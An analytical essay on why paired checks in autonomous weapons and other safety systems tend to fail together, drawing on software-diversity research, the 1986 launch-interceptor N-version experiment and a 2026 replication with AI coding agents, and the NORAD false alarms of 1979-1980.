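# Independent confirmation and common-mode failures in autonomous use-of-force decisions

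## What independent confirmation means and how checks fail together

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A government or an armed force could require independent confirmation before such a weapon uses force, meaning that a second check, with separate inputs and separate authority, must agree with the first that the target is legitimate. Engineers of nuclear reactors and aircraft have paired safety devices for decades so that one might catch what the other misses, but they have found that paired devices tend to fail on the same occasions. When two or more checks fail together because of something they share, this is usually called a common-mode or common-cause failure. The more often it happens, the less protection the second check adds.

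### One engagement, step by step

An imaginary air-defence battery guards an airfield against drones. Its radar detects an object eight kilometres away. Tracking software joins the successive echoes into a track with a height, a speed and a heading. A target recogniser, a model trained to label objects in sensor data as possible targets, classifies the track as an attack drone. Decision software compares the label and the track with rules the commander entered that morning, and the launcher fires. Nobody has touched the battery since the commander switched it on.

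Suppose the object is an air ambulance flying low and slowly. The recogniser misidentifies it, and no later step can correct the mistake, because every step after detection uses the same radar data.

A second check could happen at several points. Right after detection, an infrared camera would confirm only that something is in the air. A check between identification and decision could confirm what the thing is, which is what matters for the ambulance. A check just before firing could also catch a late change, such as an airliner crossing behind the drone, but it would have very little time. The check could also be located away from the battery. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count the munition, the launching platform, the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links as parts of one weapon system, and these parts can be spread across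 several vehicles or aircraft.

The second check needs separate inputs and separate authority, wherever it sits. Its inputs are separate if its evidence comes from a different sensor, record or physical effect than the first check's. It has separate authority if it can block the use of force and the first check cannot overrule it. A good civilian model is the reactor protection system that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) use as their standard case in *Modelling software design diversity*. It has two channels, each with its own sensors, computer and actuators, and either channel can shut the reactor down whatever the other does. The same design carries over to the battery, where either channel would be able to hold fire.

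The result is a unanimity rule, which permits force only if every check agrees, whereas a majority rule requires only that most agree. Unanimity guards against false confirmation, in which a check agrees that something is a legitimate target when it is not. But it also leads to some missed engagements, in which a real threat gets through because a check refused, was late or was unavailable.

### Three arrangements that fall short

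Redundancy ordinarily means having two copies of one device. A second radar of the same model, running the same recogniser, is useful when the first one breaks down, but it does little to protect the ambulance. Littlewood and colleagues point out that copying a component also copies its design faults, so a situation that triggers a fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. As a partial exception, they cite field records of Tandem fault-tolerant computers, in which two copies of the same software, running loosely in step, survived 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those faults appeared only in particular internal states that the two machines did not happen to share. A second copy is less likely to help when a recogniser mistakes a helicopter for a drone, because the fault lies in its response to the picture, and both copies get much the same picture.

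Sensor fusion combines several inputs into one judgement. It often improves accuracy, and a battery that fuses radar with infrared may well be better than one with radar alone. But the fusion software can let a strong radar return outweigh a doubtful infrared image. The infrared image then can't prevent the battery from firing, because only the combined judgement controls that decision.

A person who approves what one screen shows does not independently confirm it. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and they hold that this pilot has meaningful human control. The pilot may meet their test, which is whether the operator makes an informed and conscious decision with a weapon that engineers have properly tested. But if the sensors are wrong, the pilot will be wrong too, unless some evidence reaches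 the cockpit by another route. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a preprint about AI models that write and test software, observes that a person who reads the machine's conclusion before forming a view no longer errs independently of the machine. An operator with a separate camera feed would therefore have to judge the image before looking at the recogniser's label.

### The layers at which independence can be lost

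Two checks can have different housings, makers and sensors and still share something that could make both fail. The table goes through the layers, using the battery as the example.

| Layer | What the radar check and the camera check might share | How both then go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The radar tells the camera where to point | A misplaced track aims the camera at the wrong object |
| Stored data | One database of flight plans or protected sites | An outdated entry misleads both |
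| Software | One code library or clock | A single bug corrupts both answers |
| Training data | Both recognisers learned from the same images | An aircraft type missing from the images is strange to both |
| Specification | One written definition of "hostile" | Both apply a bad definition correctly |
| Operating assumption | A belief that no civil aircraft use the area | Both treat any aircraft there as military |
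| Chain of command | One headquarters sets both thresholds | One mistaken order loosens both |
| Enemy action | Both channels face the same opponent | A decoy imitates the radar echo and the heat of a real target |

The sensor layer rightly gets most of the attention, but a different sensor does nothing for the layers below it. Littlewood and colleagues discuss "functional diversity", the practice of building two channels on different physical principles. This reduces the chance that two sensors break down together, but it guarantees nothing about design faults in the processing, for which they want positive evidence.

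*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job, and the specification was a major source of faults. In one German reactor-protection experiment, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing did. Testing had removed most of the ordinary coding errors but few of the specification faults. In a second project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection software under good quality control. When the researchers ran the programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults occurred in only one program, because the teams had read the ambiguous text differently, and two occurred in a pair of programs.

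For AI models, the list of shared things is longer and harder to inspect. Ghanem names six, among them overlapping training data, a common ancestor model, and common prompts and tools. Buying the second model from another vendor avoids a shared training procedure and part of the shared ancestry, but the public training data usually still overlaps. Verification standards have long called for technical, managerial and financial independence between a system's builders and its checkers, but two organisations could meet all three requirements and still license the same model. Ghanem presents the full claim as a hypothesis still to be measured, namely that models from one source fail together when they build, defend and test software. Measurements on pairs of models point that way.

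### The arithmetic of joint error

Let *x* be a situation in which the object is not a legitimate target, such as a certain aircraft seen from a certain angle in certain weather. Let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the probabilities that the radar and camera checks, respectively, falsely confirm in *x*. If the two checks err independently within each situation, the probability that both falsely confirm in *x* is *a*(*x*) times *b*(*x*).

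The battery will meet many situations, some common and some rare, so the figure of interest is the average over all of them, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average,

E[*ab*] = E[*a*] E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The first term on the right is the product of the two average error rates, which is what people compute when they assume independence. The covariance corrects this product. It is positive when situations that are hard for the radar check tend to be hard for the camera check too, and negative when situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) derives the formula for physical components, such as pumps, that must work in varying environments.

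The correction can be large. If two checks each falsely confirm 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will err in 1 case out of 10,000. But if all the errors fall in the hardest 10% of situations, each check must err in 10% of those situations to average 1% overall. Assuming the errors are independent within the hard situations, both checks err in 1% of them, or 1 in 1,000 cases overall. Joint errors are then ten times as frequent as the first calculation predicts, although testing each check alone would still show a 1% error rate.

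That factor of ten is the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate at which two checks fail together divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. A value of 1 means independence. Bishop used the same quantity in the 1980s and called it the "dependency factor", and Ghanem proposes it for AI models. In the example, the radar check falsely confirms only in hard situations, so once it has done so, the chance that the camera check also falsely confirms is 10% instead of 1%.

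The ratio grows as the errors are concentrated in fewer situations. If they all fell in the hardest 2%, each check would err half the time there and the ratio would be 50. If they all fell in the hardest 1%, each check would err every time there, so every error would be a joint error and the second check would add nothing.

Difficulty alone produces the effect in this example, since the checks share no wire or database. The same formula covers shared parts if *x*, the description of the situation, includes their condition. For example, *x* can include "the flight-plan record is out of date", which raises both *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*).

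### Why the covariance is usually positive

The general argument comes from two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center who were studying flight-control software. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. The proportion of those programs that would fail on a given input measures how difficult that input is. Two programs picked at random, written with no contact between the programmers, face the same difficulty on every input, so *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the same function and their covariance is that function's variance. This variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens. So programs from teams that never spoke to each other will still, on average, fail together more often than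 they would if their failures were independent.

Their illustration uses two coins. Each comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore comes up tails half the time overall. Both come up tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The gap is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical example with a much larger gap, in which 99% of inputs are easy for every program and all the failures come from the remaining 1%. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37% of inputs, compared with 0.0034% if their failures were independent, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 110.

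Two checks with low error rates can still fail together, because independence depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across cases. Most of what an air-defence battery meets is probably easy, and an ambulance on an attack drone's flight path is rare. This kind of distribution makes joint failures much more common than independence would predict. Adding more checks also helps less than one would expect. Under one hypothetical distribution that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, majority voting among five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, while the independence assumption predicted a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

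### The case for deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programmers differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens when a customer forces them to differ, such as by requiring different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, so *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are no longer the same, and the covariance can shrink or even become negative. In the worked example, if the radar check made all its errors in one tenth of situations and the camera check made all its errors in a different tenth, they would never falsely confirm together. Fog gives a reason to hope for something like this, since it blinds an infrared camera but has little effect on many radars.

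Evidence for that hope is mixed. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in data from one programming experiment and negative in data from another, though they call the negative case rather contrived. Littlewood's illustration, which uses invented failure data for two types of component, is probably closer to what a buyer should expect. In it, two components of type A fail together 9.1% of the time, two of type B 7.6%, and a mixed pair 6.6%. The mixed pair does better than either matched pair, but its rate is still more than double the 2.9% that independence would give.

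The advantage of mixing methods also depends on the methods being about equally good. A poor method may fail mostly in situations that the good method handles well, yet still fail so often where the good method struggles that two channels using the good method would do better. The decision rule matters too. Under a unanimity rule, where any one working channel is enough to prevent an accident, a mixed set is the best choice on average, provided one has no reason to prefer either method. Under a majority rule with three channels, the result can reverse, and Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which three different methods do worse than three programs from one method.

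In a follow-up to the English, Norwegian and Finnish project, Bishop found a more mundane cause of negative covariance. Some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure, because one program's wrong output was always 1 and the other's was always 0. A weapon's second check would behave similarly if its errors were nearly all refusals. It would rarely repeat a false confirmation by the first check, however much the two shared, but its errors would mostly be refusals of real targets, so the rates of false confirmation and false refusal have to be stated separately.

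### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually use a cruder measure, the beta factor, which is the probability that when one channel fails, the others have failed too from a common cause. With two channels, a beta of 0.1 means that a tenth of each channel's failures also affect the other. Littlewood cites a 1981 British study that had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. Its example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand demands. To meet that target, each component could fail up to 18 times in a thousand demands if failures were independent, but only 5 times with realistic common-mode failures.

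For two checks that each falsely confirm 1% of the time, that range of beta gives between 8 and 40 joint errors in 10,000. The worked example above, with 10 in 10,000, is near the lower end. The data come from hardware, and recognition errors may not behave like mechanical failures, but they suggest that a ratio of ten is not exaggerated.

Littlewood doubts that beta stays constant as components improve. Ordinary debugging may find common and individual faults at the same rate, or common faults may be different in kind and survive it. He found little hard evidence either way, and the difference is large. Suppose each check errs 1% of the time and a tenth of those errors are common to both, so beta is 0.1. The makers then remove nine tenths of the individual errors and none of the common ones. Each check now errs only 0.19% of the time, and if the errors were independent, both checks would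 err together fewer than 4 times in a million. They still err together about once in 1,000 times, because the common errors remain and beta has risen above 0.5.

### Measuring the ratio

Measuring these quantities requires running both checks on the same cases, where the right answer is known, and counting the errors. A description of the two devices is not enough to derive them. Ghanem's version of the test compares how often the second check misses the first check's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted independently.

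The count depends on the mix of cases. If an enemy or a crowded sky raises the share of hard situations in the example from a tenth to a half, each check errs 5% of the time and both err together in 1 case out of 200, five times as often as before. Yet the coincident-failure ratio falls from 10 to 2. Because a dangerous weapon can have a low ratio, an assessor must report the joint error rate as well. Littlewood's method helps because it estimates the error rates within each kind of situation separately from how often those situations occur, so an assessor can keep the error rates and put in new frequencies for a new theatre of war.

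Establishing a small joint error rate also takes many trials. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. For once in 10,000, it requires about 46,000. Testers completed a campaign of this kind for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The trials have to resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for a weapon than for a reactor because testers can't reproduce decoys that an enemy has yet to introduce.

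Results from one pair of checks do not establish how another pair will perform. The theorems concern averages over all the programs people might write, and a particular pair can be far better or far worse than the average. Eckhardt and Lee had no measured distribution of difficulty, so they made up several, computed the consequences, and wrote that only empirical data could truly settle how serious coincident errors are.

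## Launch-interceptor programs written separately that failed together

An experiment from the same period supplied some of the data that Eckhardt and Lee lacked, and its programs happened to compute a decision to fire. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of N-version programming. In this technique, several people write separate programs for the same job, the programs run side by side on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Several teams had built such systems, but none had designed an experiment to test that assumption.

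### The launch decision

The Launch Interceptor problem came from an aerospace company and represents a small part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points on a plane, which stand for radar echoes. It determines whether to unlock a normally locked launch button.

A launch-interceptor program first tests 15 geometric conditions. Condition 1 holds if two consecutive points are further apart than a given length, and condition 2 holds if three consecutive points cannot all fit inside a circle of a given radius. Others concern the angle that three points form or the area of their triangle. Conditions 8 to 15 apply similar tests to points separated by a set number of other points.

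The program then combines the conditions in pairs. A 15-by-15 matrix specifies a connector for each pair. "And" requires both conditions to be true, "or" requires at least one, and "not used" makes the result true automatically. The results fill a second 15-by-15 matrix, whose diagonal marks which conditions matter for this launch. A condition that matters passes only if every entry in its row is true, and a condition that doesn't matter passes automatically. The program authorises a launch only if all 15 conditions pass.

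Suppose condition 1 is false, conditions 2 and 3 are true, and condition 1 counts toward the launch decision. If the connector between conditions 1 and 2 is "and", the entry for that pair is false. Condition 1 therefore does not pass, and the button stays locked whatever the other rows contain.

### One million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from this specification. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and answered questions by email. Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers used a different set of cases for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

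The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about twenty years of use. A program failed a case if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong. These results were the 15 conditions, the 225 matrix entries and the launch decision.

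The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of its tests. The average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. A program with that rate has an 87% chance of passing 200 random cases, so the screen would usually miss faults this rare.

To see how many joint failures independence would produce, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. The probability that none fails on a given case is

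*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

If *P*₀ is the probability that no program fails on a given case and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one does, then the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. If the programs failed independently, this would happen in about 127 of a million cases, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such cases. Their test statistic, the excess over the expected number divided by the standard deviation, was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

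The observed number is ten times the expected one, but it includes every case on which two or more of the 27 programs failed. A weapon with one extra check has only two checks in total, so the average over pairs of programs is more useful. Knight and Leveson list how many programs failed on each case: two programs on 551 cases, three on 343, and so on up to eight programs on two cases. These counts imply that two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 cases in a million. If failures were independent, the figure would be 0.36 in a million, so the coincident-failure ratio for an average pair was about 36.

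Some pairs were much worse or much better than that. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Program 9, also from Virginia, failed on 53 cases and shared only two of those failures with any Irvine program.

### Different mistakes, same inputs

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is 180 degrees if the other two lie in opposite directions from it, and zero if they lie in the same direction. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

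A shared mistake did not always produce many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless with unlimited precision but causes errors when the comparison uses six digits. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures, because some special cases are hard to handle correctly in several parts of the calculation. An assessor who finds no common bug in the source code of two checks therefore can't conclude that the checks will fail separately. Brilliant and colleagues also doubted that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have helped much.

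### The dispute

The result angered some supporters of the technique, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its originators, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections at length and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In his UCLA group's study of flight-control software, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since voting compares outputs, and that the UCLA papers did not report a test of whether failures coincided. They also pointed out that later testing of the flight-control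 programs found five more faults, two of them identical. This far higher proportion suggests that ordinary testing leaves the shared faults behind.

Joseph called 200 acceptance cases completely unacceptable for life-critical software. The reply was that the students had already tested their own programs, that the 200 cases only decided which programs entered the experiment, and that the programs failed less often than those in any UCLA study that had published failure rates. The launch-interceptor problem was small, but so were the UCLA flight-control programs, at about 1,300 lines. Their 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

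The critics had no data that contradicted the finding that the programs did not fail independently. A NASA-led team that included Kelly later wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and found that they did not fail independently either. The critics had a better argument that the result might not generalize, since students wrote the programs and each was a few hundred lines long. But Knight and Leveson had said from the start that the result applied to one problem and might not carry over to others. More experience does not seem to have helped within their sample. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

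### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little human help. They used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 underlying models, and asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screen. Four gave wrong answers, and the other 17 crashed or produced no usable program.

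On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, compared with six of 27 in 1986. (Ron and colleagues say 24 of the 1986 programs had failures, but the original table shows 21.) Joint failures were again more common than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Two or more programs failed on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115.36 (test statistic 29.20).

The ratio of 3.7 is lower than in 1986, but it counts each case once, whether two programs failed on it or eighteen. The published totals match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases and two others failed together on another ten. In that case, an average pair of programs both failed on about 57 cases in a million, compared with roughly 0.1 if failures were independent. By this measure, the agents' programs were far more alike in their failures than the students' programs had been.

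Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures, and the cluster contained programs in all three languages. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same cases. Using different agents helped slightly. Among pairs where both programs failed, 34 of 52 from the same agent failed on identical cases, compared with 87 of 158 from different agents. None of Codex's 11 admitted programs failed. Pairing one with any other program would therefore have produced no joint failures, but a weapon's designer can't count on finding a check that is right every time.

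Ron and colleagues did not separate the effect of the model from that of the agent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) did so in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Mixing models helped, but majority votes among three or five programs still achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

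### A hard condition and an ambiguous one

The cluster of 18 comes from conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

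The specification is clear about the circles, so that fault belongs to the programs, but its rules for conditions 3 and 10 conflict. Both conditions require the angle at the middle point to be less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. The glossary allows programmers to measure the angle clockwise or anticlockwise because the two thresholds mirror each other. However, the specification also requires them to compare all numbers to six significant digits, which breaks the symmetry.

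When ε = 3 radians, the thresholds are 0.141593 and 6.14159 to six digits. An angle of 0.141591 is below the first threshold, so the condition holds. Measured the other way round, the same angle is 6.14159 to six digits, which equals the second threshold but doesn't exceed it, so the condition doesn't hold. A programmer could therefore follow the document faithfully and still get a different result from the reference program. Ron and colleagues traced failures of programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro to this discrepancy.

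Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier team ran into ambiguities, and they believed that none of the shared faults they found came from the specification. The angle problem remained in the revised version, and their paper doesn't mention it. A second programmer working from the same document can't be relied on to catch such a fault, but someone who writes a second specification from the original purpose might.

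Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. Their counts don't support this, because the circle mistake accounts for 419 of the 429 joint failures. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the shared specification of causing shared mistakes, but published tests of how much it contributes seem to be lacking. The reactor projects that Bishop reviewed remain better evidence that specification faults cause joint failures.

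### How much the extra programs helped

Combining programs still reduced failures, even though the programs' failures were dependent. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and took the majority answer in each. Average failures per million fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups, or 68%, never failed.

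The improvement was very uneven. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and voting removed its effect. But nearly a third of the groups had two or more programs from the cluster of 18, and each of those groups failed on all 419 of the cluster's cases. Even without voting, 56% of single programs had no failures.

The table gives average failures per million cases, worked out from the published counts of both experiments.

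| Which programs must fail | Students' programs, 1986 | Agents' programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single program | 702 | 387 |
| Both of two | 13 | 57 |
| At least two of three | 37 | 131 |
| All of three | 1 | 20 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but two of them failed together about four times as often. The comparison is rough, because the 1986 test cases followed a profile that Boeing staff considered realistic, while the 2026 cases were drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs. Still, it shows how a buyer could replace both checks with ones that individually fail less often, yet make it more likely that both fail together.

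### From a wrong result to a wrongful launch

These figures don't measure the rate of wrongful launches, because a program that got one matrix entry wrong still counted as failing even if its launch decision was right. The joint failure rates are upper limits on how often two programs would both wrongly authorise a launch, but neither experiment reported how many of the failures changed the final decision. The circle mistake is worrying because, in condition 9, it can turn a refusal into a launch but never the reverse. This is because it can only make a false condition come out true, and the later steps use only "and" and "or".

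The voting rule also differs from the one a weapon would need. Both experiments counted majorities, which suits a flight-control computer that must always produce an answer. Joseph had objected that programs failing in different ways should not count as a failure of the whole system. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no output has failed too, which is true for an aircraft. An air-defence battery that requires unanimity can treat a crash or a disagreement as a refusal, so the relevant rows for false confirmation are "both of two" and "all of three". Requiring unanimity also causes more missed engagements. In 1986, at least one of three programs was wrong on about 2,070 cases in a million, and each of those errors that was a refusal would have stopped a legitimate launch by itself.

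Finally, every program received the same radar data, and the specification told programmers to assume that the data were complete and within range. The experiments therefore cover mistakes in reasoning but not errors in the sensor data. If the track of the air ambulance were wrong, even the programs that never failed could all authorise the launch while following their specification correctly.

Separate inputs can help even with faults in the code. In a pilot study on the 1986 programs, reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), Paul Ammann and John Knight took cases on which a program failed, moved each radar point by a tiny distance and ran the program again. The points ranged from −40 to 40 on each axis, and moves of between 0.001 and 0.1 were often enough to get a correct answer, though success varied widely from one fault to another. A second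 radar would introduce such small differences anyway, because two radars rarely measure a position identically. But it would still measure only position and movement, which an ambulance and a drone can have in common.

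## Two kinds of sensor for nuclear attack warning

To warn of a nuclear attack, the United States pairs sensors that respond to different physical effects, an approach called dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket's burning motor, and a ground radar later picks up echoes from the missile itself. A single natural cause should rarely produce a false alarm in both, because sunlight can resemble a rocket plume in infrared but returns no radar echo, and orbiting debris returns an echo but has no burning motor.

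Using two kinds of sensor helps only where their reports are still separate. Two of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War began in equipment that handled reports from both kinds. In another false alarm, an officer had to decide before any radar could have helped him.

### From plume to conference

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the system would track a Soviet attack. Satellites detect the missiles' burning motors shortly after launch and compare their heat with that of earlier Soviet missiles. Coastal radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes. Other radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes into their flight of about 30 minutes. To agree with the satellites, a radar should detect about one object for each exhaust plume they counted, on paths that lead back to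 the same launch areas.

In 1980, four command posts assessed the reports: NORAD (the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado), Strategic Air Command (which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and that centre's alternate in Maryland. Duty officers discussed doubtful data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

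Satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also detect many other heat sources. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and no missile attack conference during or before it.

One of the four began on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. According to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, a White House aide wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained. Satellites should have detected no plume, since no missile had been launched, but one radar's report was enough to bring in senior officers.

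In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. Both kinds of sensor could have correctly confirmed that real missiles were in flight, but this would not have established where the missiles would land or why someone had fired them.

### The published instruction

The fullest public source on later practice is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is now responsible for nuclear forces. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy obtained in 2018 by the Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs. Hayes warns that newer rules may have replaced the instruction.

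The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection separates a possible launch from noise such as solar glare. Discrimination determines whether the missile threatens the United States or its interests, and notification sends the result to the command posts. Managers also rate the infrared and radar systems' coverage of a threat area as green for 75% or more, yellow for 25% to just under 75%, and red for less than 25%, so commanders can tell when one kind of sensor is largely missing. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command can't make the assessment.

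All of those steps are doctrine, and Hayes infers that they and dual phenomenology are meant to ensure that only corroborated events lead to nuclear alerts. That is a reasonable reading, but the passages he quotes define coverage by both kinds of sensor and don't forbid a response when only one has reported. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls dual phenomenology a requirement, but he also writes that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, who has sole authority over nuclear use. The public evidence therefore supports a standard for warning more clearly than a rule against launching without confirmation. If the radar detects nothing, that is a reason to doubt the satellite, but the radar's operators have no known power to stop a retaliatory strike.

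The same instruction contains two safeguards that are easy to confuse with the use of two kinds of sensor. In "stereo" coverage, two infrared satellites view an area from different angles. This improves the estimate of a missile's position, but both satellites still detect heat. "Two action release" requires one operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to send a report from a regional warning unit. This prevents accidental reports, and a site commander can suspend it in a crisis.

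### A practice raid on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD accidentally fed simulated data into the live warning computer. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. UPI (2019) recounts that alarms sounded at several command sites at once. Those sites received NORAD's processed results, so their screens repeated the same error and could not independently confirm an attack.

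The satellites and radars were working properly, but the simulated data entered the system further along, where reports from both came together. A simulated raid can include whatever both would report in a real one, so an officer who saw satellite and radar reports agree on a NORAD screen could not have told from that whether the attack was real.

By most accounts, officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude there was no attack, and the threat assessment conference did not become a missile attack conference. The procedure let officers compare information, but the alarm ended because they judged the raid to be false, based on data that had not passed through the contaminated computer.

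To keep tests from putting false data into the live system, the Air Force built a separate site for developing and testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Other faults in the shared computer could still affect every display that depends on it.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines, and NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. After that, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

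A chip had failed in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines, with the missile counts set to zero. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens were correct, but its staff had no display of the outgoing messages.

The other command posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the newest coastal radars, and those displays showed no missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that the posts dismissed the alarm within minutes also because the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts were seeing different attacks. This was partly luck, because if the chip had sent the same believable number to every post, only the direct displays would have contradicted it. Those displays did not include data from the radars that watched for intercontinental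 missiles, which reported only to NORAD. If the chip had failed during a real satellite alarm, the other posts could not have used those radars to check NORAD's message.

The rules made the incident worse. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference set off further precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

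NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, states that the incident did not reach that level.

Afterwards, Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The same comparison had exposed the error. NORAD also added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test its lines. In the meantime, it switched to a backup computer. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive describes the backup as having "completely different hardware and software", though it lacked some of the displays that helped with detailed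 assessment.

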